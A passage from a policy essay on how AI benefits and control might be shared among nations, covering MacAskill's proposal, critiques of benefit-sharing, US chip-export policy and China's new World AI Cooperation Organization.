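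MacAskill argues for the penalties on the grounds that one reckless developer could endanger everybody, and the same reasoning supports pressure on states that refuse nuclear inspections. But this argument justifies the ban on unsafe training better than it justifies the position of the founders, who would control which developers may train powerful models and would own the project that is allowed to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the recognised nuclear powers a similar privilege, though it also commits them to disarmament talks.

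Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think sharing will probably reinforce the power of the United States and China. They compare it to foreign aid, which states use to win influence, and doubt it will help poorer countries build their own AI. They say earlier schemes have rarely reduced imbalances of power. Countries that supply genetic material for medical research usually don't receive a fair share of the products, and poorer countries have gained little from space exploration, although the United Nations called for it to benefit everyone. O'Keefe also admits that many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's sharing programmes have fallen short.

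Countries have sometimes won better terms by withholding something others needed. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO, because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed that companies using shared samples would commit to providing vaccines or other help in a pandemic. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could bargain similarly over AI, since it is OpenAI's second-largest market.

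Refusing an offer can also do harm. Kenyan patients might prefer a foreign AI doctor now to a Kenyan one in ten years. A country can reasonably depend on foreign AI for medicine while keeping its courts, army and power grid on systems it controls.

### What the United States and China offer now

American policy is mostly to sell AI to other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy advanced chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and barred sales to adversaries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. In July Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help American companies export complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with government financing. Foreign buyers would get useful technology, but no share of the profits and no vote on the models.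 The terms can also change quickly, as the Commerce Department's chip restrictions of 16 November 2026 show.

Some research institutes openly advise Washington to treat these exports as a source of influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a system of country tiers, treating partners such as India and Poland better, and using chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries. CNAS (2025) advised the government to support useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for powerful computers of their own. It also wanted safeguards to keep Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from overtaking the United States in computing power. Neither institute speaks for the government, but following CNAS's advice would mean deliberately creating the dependence that critics fear.

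China offers other nations membership of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed it, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set it up (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones (Arab48, 2026, *بقيادة صينية*, in Arabic). The agreement's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*).

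António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. A seat in the new Shanghai organization may not be worth much, since the aims Xinhua reports don't include a right to direct Chinese models or share in their profits. President Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), in Greek. That is fewer than 40 for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. But China is offering a formal role to countries that MacAskill's plan would leave outside the group of founders, and it doesn't ask them to support democracy in return.

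Neither government offers other countries control over its most capable AI. Poorer countries' most secure option today is to download models from companies such as DeepSeek, which publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after a quarrel with its maker's government. But they would need their own computers to run it, and it would become less useful as the leading companies built better models.
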